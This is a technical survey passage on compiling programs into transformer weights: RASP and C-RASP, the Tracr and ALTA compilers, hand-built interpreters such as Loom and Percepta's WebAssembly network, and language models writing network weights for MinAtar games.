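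The equivalence also predicts how deep a network must be. For strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks, a transformer with k layers can recognise those with exactly k + 2 blocks, but not those with exactly k + 3. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang trained transformers with one to ten layers and tested them on longer strings. At the predicted depth, accuracy was at least 95% for up to nine layers, but only 62% for ten. With one layer too few, it was between 22% and 77%. This is a sharper test than the one in 2021, because a proof rules out any program that needs fewer layers.

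But if a transformer rounds its attention weights too, they all become zero beyond some input length, and the head can no longer attend to anything. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers with fixed precision throughout are equivalent to a smaller language, C-RASP₊, whose programs can compare counts with constants but can't compare one growing count with another. C-RASP₊ can still express the "hello" recogniser, but it can't express a test for whether a string has more a's than b's. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that this test needs precision that grows with the input.

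The loss is less serious for strings of bounded length. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that one can convert any C-RASP program into a C-RASP₊ program that agrees with it on all strings up to a chosen length, and that its size grows only polynomially. They also show that two formalisms with the same expressive power can need very different numbers of layers. C-RASP₊ can express exactly the same languages as a simple temporal logic (a language for statements such as "an *a* has occurred before"). To describe a string of 1,000 a's, the logic needs a formula of depth 1,000, which translates into 1,000 layers, while C-RASP₊ needs only one layer, which is also enough in experiments.

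Softmax attention with more precision can do things that C-RASP can't. C-RASP can express only linear conditions on counts, such as "at least twice as many a's as b's". *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) trained softmax transformers on non-linear conditions, such as the square of the number of a's being at least the number of b's, and reported test accuracies of about 99%. These are only results on samples, but they suggest that a task without a C-RASP program may still be feasible in practice.

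Two papers study how to translate transformers back into programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) defines D-RASP, a version of RASP with real-valued activations. With rounded results and rational parameters, a fragment of D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. But the proofs don't provide a practical way to extract programs from trained models. According to *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026), the existing translations into C-RASP work only for a class of idealised transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced another variant, RASP-L, to help predict which programs training finds.

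### What a RASP program proves

A correct RASP program meets the representation condition under idealised arithmetic. It proves that some transformer with the stated layers and heads computes the function, given exact selection, arbitrary elementwise functions and unlimited precision. A C-RASP program supports the stronger claim that ordinary softmax attention is enough. Weiss and her co-authors pointed out that RASP doesn't determine how wide the network must be, and they left calculating the weights outside the scope of their work. Compilers such as Tracr and ALTA have to supply both the width and the weights.

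## Tracr and ALTA, compilers from programs to weights

A RASP program determines how many layers and heads a network needs but doesn't specify its weight matrices. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, constructs those matrices. It can compile programs for every task in the 2021 RASP paper, although Lindner's team had to rewrite a few of them first. In 2024, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues presented ALTA, a second language and compiler, which allows loops and stores MLPs much more compactly than Tracr does. They also tested whether ordinary training finds the programs they had compiled.

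### From a program to matrices

Programmers write RASP for Tracr in Python. *Tracr* lists six steps between the program and the weights:

1. The compiler turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output.
2. It lists the values that each node can produce. The user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance, so every list is finite, though it may include values that never occur in practice.
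3. It translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and a selector with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each block comes after the blocks whose results it needs. Blocks that don't depend on each other can share a layer. Finding the smallest arrangement would take a combinatorial search, so Tracr uses rules of thumb, which sometimes leave more layers than necessary.
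5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and stacks the blocks into a network.
6. It merges the blocks within each layer, splits each head into the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and writes out the numbers.

Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft until the last step. Craft has the same role as assembly language in an ordinary compiler. It labels every dimension, so the code for an attention head can refer to `tokens:x` instead of, say, the third column.

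The lists from step 2 matter because of how Tracr stores variables. A categorical variable gets a one-hot block, and a numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds the number itself. A count from 0 to 9 takes ten dimensions in categorical form and one in numerical form. The programmer has to choose between the forms because some operations work with only one of them. Heads can compare keys and queries only if they are categorical. One-hot vectors make this easy, since the score for any pair of values is a single entry in a matrix. But heads can't average categorical values. The average of (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) is (½,0,½), which doesn't stand for any value, so a head may fetch a categorical variable only if it never selects more than one position.

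MLPs with categorical inputs work as lookup tables. If an operation has two inputs, the table has an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each need 10,000 entries. An MLP with a numerical input divides the number line into intervals around the values from step 2 and gives each interval its own output. Tracr uses this method to compute w from 1/w, a step assumed in RASP. A list of at most ten tokens produces only a few fractions, and the MLP needs to be correct only for those.

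### The share of x so far

The main example in *Tracr* is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far equal "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program should return 1, 1/2 and 2/3 on the input x, a, x. Its second line makes each position select itself and everything before it. This is necessary because Tracr, like RASP, lets every position attend to the whole input by default.

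Tracr puts a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of every input. For a vocabulary of "a" and "x" and inputs of up to three tokens, the residual stream needs the following dimensions. Each column is the vector of one position after the embedding:

```
              BOS    x    a    x
tokens:BOS     1     0    0    0
tokens:a       0     0    1    0
tokens:x       0     1    0    1
indices:0      0     1    0    0
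indices:1      0     0    1    0
indices:2      0     0    0    1
one            1     1    1    1
is_x           0     0    0    0
frac_prevs     0     0    0    0
```

The tokens and indices are categorical, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical. The dimension `one` always holds a 1, which gives the blocks a constant to use. The paper's version has a larger vocabulary and takes longer inputs. It has 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input.

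Only the last two rows change as the vectors pass through the network:

| After | `is_x` at x, a, x | `frac_prevs` at x, a, x |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 (idle) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 2/3 |
| MLP 2 (idle) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 2/3 |

The program needs one MLP followed by one attention head. But each transformer layer applies attention before its MLP, so the compiled network has two layers, and half of its blocks do nothing.

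The working head combines queries and keys through one matrix, W_QK, before step 6 splits it in two. Leaving out the rows and columns that contain only zeros, it looks like this:

```
                     key dimension
query dimension      indices:0  indices:1  indices:2  tokens:BOS
indices:0                1          0          0          0
indices:1                1          1          0          0
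indices:2                1          1          1          0
one                      0          0          0         1/2
```

Tracr multiplies the whole matrix by 100 to make the attention sharp. At "a", which has index 1, the scores are 50 for BOS, 100 for the first "x", 100 for "a" itself and 0 for the last "x". After softmax, the first "x" and "a" each get a weight of 1/2, and BOS gets about 10⁻²². The head averages `is_x` over those two positions and writes the result, (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, into `frac_prevs`. At the last position, it averages 1, 0 and 1 to get 2/3.

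The score of 50 for BOS has no visible effect here, but many programs depend on it because a softmax head must always attend to something, while a row of a RASP selector can be empty. When a position has no match, BOS gets a score of 50 and everything else gets 0, so the head attends to BOS and returns the value stored there, which is normally 0.

BOS also makes counting simpler, as the start marker did in the histogram. If Tracr raises the entry in the last row from 1/2 to 1, BOS scores 100 and is selected every time, so `selector_width` needs only one head and one MLP.

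### What Tracr leaves out

RASP lets a program join selectors with *and*, *or* and *not*. Tracr doesn't allow this, with minor exceptions, because attention scores can't generally express the result. Suppose each of two selectors gives a matching position a score of 1, and a designer adds the scores to get *or*. A position that matches both gets 2, and a position that matches one gets 1. After scaling, these become 200 and 100, and softmax gives the second position practically no weight, although *or* should treat the two equally. An appendix to *Tracr* proves that no other attention matrix solves this in general if the selectors' variables occupy separate dimensions.

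The programmer can get around the restriction by having an MLP combine the variables first. For instance, the MLP can store each word and its position as a single pair, and one selector can then apply any test to the pairs. But a hundred words and ten positions need 1,000 dimensions as pairs, compared with 110 when stored separately.

The compiled networks have no layer normalisation. They can use a causal mask, but this breaks programs that rely on later tokens, such as the usual one for computing the input's length. *Tracr* points out that its programs return one definite sequence, while the circuits in language models raise and lower the probabilities of words.

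Besides `frac_prevs`, the paper shows several other compiled programs:

| Program | Output | Layers | Idle blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | Share of "x" so far | 2 | First attention, last MLP |
| `pair_balance` | Share of opening brackets so far, minus share of closing brackets | 2 | First attention |
| `sort_unique` | The tokens in order, if all are different | 2 | Last MLP |
| `sort` | The tokens in order, repeats allowed | 3 | First attention, last MLP |

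`pair_balance` runs `frac_prevs` once for opening brackets and once for closing brackets, but needs no extra layers because the two copies run side by side. A larger program uses `pair_balance` to check sequences with two types of brackets, testing that neither type's balance is ever negative and that both are zero at the end. This test would accept "({)}", in which each type balances by itself but the two aren't properly nested.

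### ALTA's loops

A Tracr network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. ALTA's layers all share the same weights, so the programmer writes one layer and the network applies it repeatedly. The number of repetitions can depend on the input. This design, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2019 as the Universal Transformer, gives ALTA the loops that RASP lacks. A loop ends when a variable specified in the program indicates that the work is finished.

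An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and a function for the MLP. One of the examples by Shaw and colleagues computes parity, that is, whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as its own bit, and a variable `done`, which starts as 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Two heads fetch both variables from the position to the left. If the left neighbour is done and the current position isn't, the MLP adds the neighbour's parity to its own, where 1 + 1 gives 0, and sets `done` to 1. For the input 1, 0, 1:

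| After | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First pass | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Second pass | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The final 0 means the number of ones is even. Each position sends an exact bit to the next, so the program avoids the shrinking differences that arise when a head counts the ones, but it needs about one pass per bit.

### MLPs as lists of rules

ALTA stores the MLP as a list of rules instead of a table of all combinations. One of the parity rules is "if `done` is 0, the neighbour's `done` is 1, the neighbour's `parity` is 1 and `parity` is 1, set `parity` to 0". Each rule uses one hidden neuron, which works much like the neuron for "the cat". It adds the one-hot entries for the rule's four conditions and subtracts 3, so the result is 1 if all four hold and at most 0 otherwise. The neuron's output weights are −1 for "`parity` is 1" and +1 for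 "`parity` is 0", so adding the MLP's output to the residual stream replaces the old value with the new one.

The parity program needs seven rules. Two change `parity`, one sets `done`, and four erase what the heads have fetched so the next pass can write into the same dimensions. If the neighbour's parity is 0, nothing changes, so no rule is needed. A complete table for the four variables would have 16 entries.

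The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. To check whether five letters form one of 10,000 known words, a table needs 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, while a list of rules needs 10,000. ALTA can find the rules by running the programmer's Python function on every combination of values. Larger programs have too many combinations for this, so the programmer has to write the rules more directly.

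ALTA's heads can test only whether a key equals the query or belongs to a set, though an earlier MLP can prepare keys and queries that turn other comparisons into this form. ALTA's interpreter reports an error if a program uses the result of a head that selected nothing. An MLP can use a numerical variable only after rounding it to one of a preset list of values. As in Tracr, there is no layer normalisation, and programs can't return probabilities.

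### Adding numbers and parsing commands

The addition program adds numbers the way people do on paper. For 34 + 56, it keeps a pointer on the current digit of each number and a third on the place for the next digit of the answer. It adds 4 and 6, writes 0, carries 1 and moves all three pointers one place to the left. Then it adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 and writes 9.

The largest of the main examples solves SCAN, a set of tasks that Lake and Baroni published in 2018 to test whether networks can recombine familiar words in new ways. The input is a command such as "jump twice", and the output is a list of actions, here JUMP JUMP. The ALTA program first parses the command into a tree. It moves "jump" onto a stack and recognises it as a complete phrase, then adds "twice" and recognises "phrase + twice" as a larger phrase. Once the tree is complete, the program walks through it and writes out the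 actions. It uses extra token positions as memory for the stack, the tree and the output.

| Task | MLP width | Heads | Passes through the layer | Test of the compiled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 | 2 | About one per bit | 100% on strings of up to 40 bits |
| Addition | 884 | 6 | Digits in the longer number, plus 2 | 100% on sampled pairs of 1 to 50 digits |
| SCAN | Under 2,000 | 13 | Up to 512 | 100% on the entire dataset |

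The SCAN program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, too many for a complete table. According to Shaw and colleagues, nobody had previously constructed a transformer that solves SCAN. But 512 passes is a lot for commands of a few words, and they thought a program with fewer probably exists.

A designer computing parity can trade one resource for another. The looping program needs only seven hidden neurons for inputs of any length. Shaw's team also compiled a single-layer version that counts all the ones with one head and looks up whether the total is odd, but its lookup table grows with the largest possible count. Chiang and Cholak had earlier designed a two-layer transformer with a fixed set of weights, but its numbers need more precision as inputs get longer.

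### Training the same kinds of network

After showing that suitable weights exist, Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained eight transformers on parity with strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The networks had 8 or 40 layers, with shared or separate weights, and encoded either each position's number or the distances between positions. All eight reached 100% accuracy on strings of up to 20 bits. On longer strings they scored between 49% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On strings with more than 20 ones, none scored above 52%.

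One of these networks had 40 layers with shared weights and relative distances, so it could represent the looping program at every length in the test. After training, it scored 54% on the longer strings. This clearly shows that a network can fail to learn a program it can represent.

To find out where training goes wrong, the researchers gave the network much more supervision. They ran a compiled program and recorded the values of all variables before and after the MLP on every pass. Then they trained an MLP to reproduce these steps and put it into a network whose other weights came from the compiler. They did this for the counting program and for two versions of the looping program, one in which a head attends one position to the left and one in which it attends to a position by its number.

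| Program | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping, one place to the left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looping, numbered positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |

Both failures occur because the training strings have at most 20 bits. They have no position 25, so training can't teach the network what to do there. They also never reach a count of 25, so the lookup table has no entry for it. The version that looks one place to the left uses the same seven rules at every position, and short strings already use all seven.

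Shaw's team turned this explanation into a test that requires no training. They remove every rule and position that a program never uses on the training data, then check whether the rest still works on the test data. For the three parity programs, the stripped versions failed in the same places as the trained networks. A proof supports the test, but only for the MLP. If some rule or condition is superfluous on the training data, training could change a weight in the compiled MLP without making any of the MLP's steps worse. If nothing is superfluous, a small change to any single weight increases the training loss. In that case, training could settle at the compiled weights, but it is not guaranteed to reach them.

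The looping program did well, but the researchers had supplied the algorithm, the correct value of every variable at every step and all the weights outside the MLP. Gradient descent learned only seven rules, from examples of those rules, which is much easier than discovering that a loop would help.

Ordinary training instead produced networks that behaved like the counting program, possibly because that program has fewer layers. Training didn't favour the program with fewer rules, since the training data require 31 of the counting program's rules and seven of the looping program's.

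The SCAN experiments support the same conclusion. They used versions of the dataset in which the test commands are longer than the training commands or combine the same elements differently. The compiled program still solved every test command after the researchers removed the rules that the training commands don't use, so the training data covered every rule needed for the test. But trained transformers with between 2 and 256 layers in each half got only 1% to 13% of the test commands right, and extra layers didn't help. All of them fitted the training data, even with two layers, so there must be a shallow solution that works on the training commands but fails on most of the test commands.

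The comparison isn't exact, because the trained networks had separate parts for reading the command and writing the actions, while the compiled network does both in one. Still, hand-set weights did something here that training on examples didn't achieve in any variant.

### Writing the programs

Compilation is automatic, but somebody has to write the program first. While building *TracrBench*, a collection of compiled networks for testing interpretability methods, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) found that RASP is hard to learn and takes a lot of work to write. RASP processes all positions at once, so a program can't step through a list item by item. This is why the ten-number sorter had to start by counting how many numbers were smaller than each one.

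Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore tried to have language models write the programs. GPT-4-turbo did best, writing correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 tasks with 20 worked examples in its prompt and up to five attempts per task. Claude 3 Opus passed 46%. In Python, GPT-4-turbo passed 96% of the same tasks. Most of the RASP successes were on easy tasks, and when each task was weighted by the number of RASP operations, GPT-4-turbo scored only 0.29 out of 1. Thurnherr and Scheurer blamed the scarcity of RASP code in the models' training data and expected later models to do better. These figures are for 2024 models and are no guide to current ones. People wrote the programs that the models couldn't, which brought the collection to 121.

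The collection also shows how much computation a compiler can replace with a lookup table. One program tests whether each number in a list is prime, using a single elementwise operation in RASP. Python computes the answer for every number in the vocabulary before the network is built, and the MLP only stores the results. Many of the other tasks, such as sines, factorials and square roots, can work the same way.

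Compilation does not protect against mistakes in the program either. The prime test printed in *TracrBench* tries divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number, so it tries none for 4 and counts 4 as prime. A compiled network would do the same. *Tracr* prints `sort_unique` with "smaller than or equal to" where it needs "smaller than", so each number is included in the count that sets its own position. Every number therefore lands one place too late, and the largest drops out. The version in *TracrBench* has the right comparison.

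Most programs in the collection use between three and ten RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters, about one three-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1-8B. In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of language models and compilers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged that this kind of compilation was still significantly limited in the scale of its programs and the variety of their operations. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that, until recently, people who wanted a program in weights had to use such a compiler or set the numbers by hand. It describes networks whose weights language models wrote out themselves.

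## Interpreters and general computers written into weights

Tracr and ALTA build a new network for every program. A designer can instead write one interpreter into the weights and supply each program as part of the input. The same network can then run different programs without any change to its weights, as a processor runs whatever software is in its memory. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) presents such a network, designed by hand. In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced one that runs programs written in C.

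### A computer with one instruction

The input to Giannou's network is a table of numbers with one column per position. Some columns hold the program, one instruction in each. Others hold memory, and the rest are a scratchpad for intermediate results. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. One pass through the network executes one instruction and produces an updated table, which becomes the input to the next pass. Without this loop, the network would need more layers for every extra instruction in the program.

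The only instruction is SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise, it continues to the next instruction. Given unlimited memory, this instruction can express any computer program. For example, a program can add 3 to 5 using a spare cell that holds 0. It subtracts 3 from the spare cell, which leaves −3, then subtracts −3 from 5, which leaves 8.

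Each instruction takes ten layers:

| Step | Layers |
|---|---|
| Copy the current instruction into the scratchpad | 1 |
| Fetch the two numbers | 1 |
| Subtract | 3 |
| Write the result to memory | 1 |
| Test whether the result is zero or negative | 1 |
| Update the program counter | 2 |
| Correct small errors | 1 |

To fetch a number, an attention head has to find the column with the right address. The network stores addresses in binary, with −1 in place of 0, so address 5 becomes (1, −1, 1) in three bits. The dot product of this vector with itself is 3, and with any other three-bit address it is at most 1. This minimum gap of 2 stays the same however many addresses there are.

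Softmax still leaves a small error in every read, and these errors would build up over thousands of passes if the last layer didn't correct them. Every correct entry in the table is −1, 0 or 1, so a few ReLUs can restore a slightly wrong entry to its exact value, as long as the error stays below a margin that the designer sets at less than one half.

Giannou and colleagues also replaced subtraction with a choice of built-in functions. The resulting network has nine layers plus the layers of its deepest function. A calculator built this way has 12 layers, and a version that trains a small neural network by gradient descent has 13. Some of the functions are approximate. The upper bound on the error of the calculator's 1/x function is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of heads, so halving the bound takes four times as many heads.

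*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers. It needs so few mainly because all 22 use the same subtraction circuit, with their inputs prepared differently. That circuit takes one layer instead of Giannou's three, and Turkcan checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. A compiler translates a subset of C into the machine's instructions. The default network has 4.7 million parameters and holds programs of up to 928 instructions, enough for a Snake game or a simple 3D game. Adding an instruction for writing to a computed address shortened a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

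### Percepta's interpreter

Looped networks have no causal mask and rewrite their entire table on every pass, whereas a language model can only append tokens to its text. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, described a network that he and others at Percepta built to work within this restriction. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ programs can be compiled to. Given a WebAssembly program, the network generates a record of the program's execution, token by token.

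To compute 3 + 5, the program pushes 3 and 5 onto a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The network generates four tokens for each value and a fifth that records, among other things, how the height of the stack changes:

| Instruction | Value | Change in height | New height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| Push 5 | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 8 | −1 | 1 |

The network computes the height from the recorded changes instead of storing it. A head that attends equally to all the changes gets their average, here 1/3, and multiplying by the number of entries gives the current height, 1. The position in the program is also a running sum. To read the stack or memory, a head has to find the latest value written at a given address.

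The network has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 dimensions and 18 heads per layer, so each head works with two dimensions. Tzamos reported more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and runs of millions of steps. His main demonstration is a compiled Sudoku solver, which the network ran with 100% accuracy on hard puzzles. It solved a famously difficult one by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. A summary on daily.dev also lists the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs items from two sets to minimize a total, such as distance or time.

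According to Tzamos, the network's execution is correct whenever the compiled solver is correct. A proof that the interpreter handles every instruction correctly in the number format it actually uses would establish this, whereas solved Sudokus show only a sample of the interpreter's behaviour.

### Finding an address on a parabola

The lookup uses the same idea as the compact previous-token head that stores j and j². The value at address i has the key (2i, −i²), and a head looking for address q uses the query (q, 1). The score is their dot product:

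2qi − i² = q² − (q − i)²

The term (q − i)² is zero when i = q and positive otherwise, so the right address always scores highest. For q = 3:

| Address i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

A copy of Percepta's post from 22 March 2026 prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. With that key, a search for any non-negative address would return the largest address in memory. But Tzamos calls the squared term a penalty, so he evidently meant it to be negative.

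An ordinary decoder scores every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation than the last. Two-dimensional keys allow a faster search. Each key is a point in a plane, the query is a direction, and the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around all the points. The corners have a natural order around the edge, so a program can find the right one by binary search.

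Suppose memory contains addresses 0 to 7 and q is 3. Address 3 scores 9 and address 4 scores 8, so the scores are falling and the highest-scoring address is 3 or lower. Address 2 scores higher than address 1, and address 3 scores higher than address 2, so the answer is 3. This search took three comparisons, and a million addresses would take about 20. Tzamos notes that three-dimensional heads are also possible, but that efficiency falls quickly as dimensions are added.

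The shortcut requires hard attention, since softmax uses every score to calculate the attention weights. Tzamos suggested approximating softmax by averaging only the few best matches. The speed therefore depends on both the network's weights and special software for running it.

### When the squares get too large

FP32 stores every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, which is the square of 4,096. The square of 4,097 is 16,785,409, which FP32 rounds to 16,785,408. If the computer rounds after each operation, a search for address 4,097 gives the same score to addresses 4,096, 4,097, 4,098 and 4,099. Tzamos's hard attention averages the values of tied keys, so the head would return the average of four unrelated values.

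Repeated writes cause a second difficulty. In the example above, the network first writes 3 at the bottom of the stack and later writes 8 in the same place. Both entries have the same key, so a head that used only this key would average them and read 5.5. The designer could add a small bonus to the score of later writes, but the bonus must stay below 1 or it could outweigh a difference in address. Telling a million steps apart within that range takes about 20 binary digits. FP32 keeps 24, which leaves four for the square of the address, enough only for addresses 0 to 3. The lookup software could instead discard old entries, but then part of the memory's behaviour would come from the software rather than the weights.

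Tzamos explains the lookup without mentioning rounding. Switching to FP64 would be an easy fix for the first problem, because its 53 significant binary digits would keep squares exact for addresses up to about 95 million. However, language models normally run in lower precision.

Other designers avoid squares. Giannou and Turkcan match addresses bit by bit. Address 4,097 takes 13 bits, so the right address scores 13 and every other address scores at most 11. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), a theoretical construction, also looks up memory by the bits of the address. Matching by bits requires one dimension per bit in each head, so the search in a plane no longer works. *llm provable computer*, an independent implementation, keeps two-dimensional keys but uses the step number as the score when it looks for the latest write. FP32 represents step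 numbers exactly for the first 16.7 million steps.

### What outsiders reproduced

*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, reports that Percepta's post came without code or weights. It describes how Oskar, a software architect with no background in machine learning, had an AI system rebuild the idea from the post in a day and a half. Their network has 12 instructions and 964 fixed parameters. On every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers and one for multiplication by repeated addition, it produced the same tokens as an ordinary interpreter. With 50,000 entries in memory, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan.

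They also tried to train a network to execute programs. It learned to fetch the right numbers from the stack but had trouble adding them. At best, it got 39 of 50 execution records entirely right. The hand-set version worked as soon as they returned to it.

The project has since grown to 55 instructions modelled on part of WebAssembly. In *llm-as-computer*, oaustegard reports runs of more than a million steps. This is good evidence that the method works for small programs, but it doesn't confirm Percepta's own results, because the network is different. Long runs also don't necessarily test the precision limit, since a loop can take a million steps while using only ten memory addresses.

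Percepta later published its own code under an open-source licence in a repository called transformer-vm, which it updated on 25 March 2026. According to its description, the repository includes the fast lookup and a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Percepta announced an interpreter, not a language model that contains one. Tzamos presents pairing the network with a larger, general-purpose model as a possible next step.

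### From running any program to designing networks

A program that runs on such a network is part of the input, not the network. So even if one set of weights can run any program that fits in memory, it doesn't follow that people can design whatever network they like. Someone who wants Percepta's network to solve Sudokus writes a solver in C and doesn't need to know anything about attention. This is ordinary programming, and it helps only with tasks that people could already program.

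Universality is also a weak requirement. SUBLEQ meets it using only subtraction and jumps, but writing most software that way would be impractical. A universal network meets the representation condition for a huge range of functions, but it doesn't make any of them easier to specify.

The interpreter is a better example of design. Its builders had an exact specification and chose weights to match it. For Loom, Turkcan understood Giannou's earlier design well enough to replace its three subtraction layers with one, proved the replacement correct and tested it exhaustively. This is close to the engineering Olah had hoped for, though people already knew how to build such a machine in silicon. Error-correcting layers also let designers deal with some kinds of fragility in advance. Loom's last layer, for example, restores any stored bit that has drifted by up to 0.1.

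### An ordinary computer at extra cost

One objection is that these networks only emulate an ordinary computer, and do it slowly. Percepta's figures support this. The network generates 30,000 tokens a second and uses up to five per instruction, so it executes between 6,000 and 30,000 instructions a second, while a single processor core executes billions. In three minutes it generates 5.4 million tokens and so executes at most 5.4 million instructions, which a processor would finish in a few milliseconds. The fast lookup narrows the gap only slightly, because it still needs about 20 comparisons to do what ordinary memory does in one access.

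Oaustegard's project includes a much faster version, written in the programming language Mojo, that runs at 67 to 126 million steps a second. At the top speed, a modern processor has about 30 clock cycles for each step. That is too few for full matrix multiplications through several layers, so this version presumably skips most of them and is fast because it runs as an ordinary interpreter instead of a network.

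Tzamos replies that the computation happens within the model's own generation. When a model calls a tool, it pauses and receives only an answer, whereas Percepta's network writes out every intermediate step without handing over control. This could be useful if a model needed to react halfway through a calculation. But an external interpreter can also log its steps, and it can run beside the model with very little delay. The demonstrations show a small network running finished programs, so they don't show whether a language model would change course in response to an intermediate step. Other developers have since compiled processors into existing language models. Examples include QwenPU and Qwenputer, which *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists among its predecessors. However, adding a processor to a model doesn't show that it works better than a tool call.

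Another reply is that the computation may be differentiable, so training could send error signals back through it. Austegard.com calls this the most likely reason to prefer compiled weights to an ordinary WebAssembly program. For example, a model could use the errors in its final answers to learn which numbers to pass to a built-in calculator.

The designs that make these machines exact also block most of those signals. Hard attention picks the same address after any small enough change in the query, so the gradient for the address is zero, though a gradient can still pass through the value the head fetches. The network also produces a discrete token between steps, which blocks the gradient there. Giannou's error-correcting layer has the same effect, since its output is flat around each correct value.

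Softmax would restore the gradients, but also the blending. In the search for address 3 above, softmax without extra scaling gives the right address a weight of only 0.56 and mixes in its neighbours. Sharper attention reduces the mixing but also shrinks the gradient. A compromise may work, such as training with soft attention and switching to hard attention afterwards, but neither Percepta's demonstrations nor the reproduction trained anything through a compiled interpreter.

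## Tasks with and without a program to write down

People could fully specify sorting, parity and the instructions of WebAssembly before anyone chose a weight. They mostly train networks for tasks they can't specify this way. Nobody has a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a cat, or for which film reviews are favourable. To set weights by hand for such a task, a designer first has to find a specification.

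### Curve detectors copied from a trained network

One source of a program is a network that has already learned the task. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied a small family of neurons in InceptionV1, a trained image classifier. These neurons respond to curves, each at its own orientation, and the network builds them over several layers. The first layers detect edges, the next combine edges into lines, and later ones combine lines into short curves and then longer ones. A curve neuron has positive weights from detectors whose orientation fits the curve at that point, and negative weights from those whose orientation doesn't. The neurons for different orientations are roughly rotated copies of each other, so the same design can be used for the whole family.

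The researchers then wrote a Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this plan. They took the sequence of stages and the pattern of positive and negative connections from InceptionV1, but chose the individual weights rather than copying or training them. The artificial neurons responded to curves much as InceptionV1's own curve detectors do. Substituting the artificial neurons for those detectors recovered part of the accuracy that InceptionV1 loses when the detectors are removed.

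This is evidence that people can set the weights of a perceptual component by hand. But a curve is easy to define geometrically, and Cammarata's team didn't have to solve the harder problem of deciding which features an image classifier should have, because they could read them from a network that was already trained.

### A Breakout player in one reply

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, could write working networks from scratch. They called the practice weight-space programming. Their experiments also covered reading and repairing trained networks, including an edit that stopped a small language model from getting stuck in loops.

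The writing experiments used three games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari benchmark. For each game, Astra received the rules and source code and had to print every weight of the network in a single reply. It could not run code or play a test game. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of a 10 × 10 grid to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks out bricks. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights and two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

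Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began repeating the work the day after the post appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek and colleagues report scores close to the original's on Breakout, higher on Asterix and lower on Seaquest. The last two columns are for the original team's comparison networks, which learned by trial and error using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

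| Game | Astra, original | Astra, replication | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 16 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 26 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |

The PPO networks were probably badly tuned, so their much lower Breakout scores aren't good evidence that writing the weights beats training them. Goworek and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuned PPO reached 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although the two set-ups may count points differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

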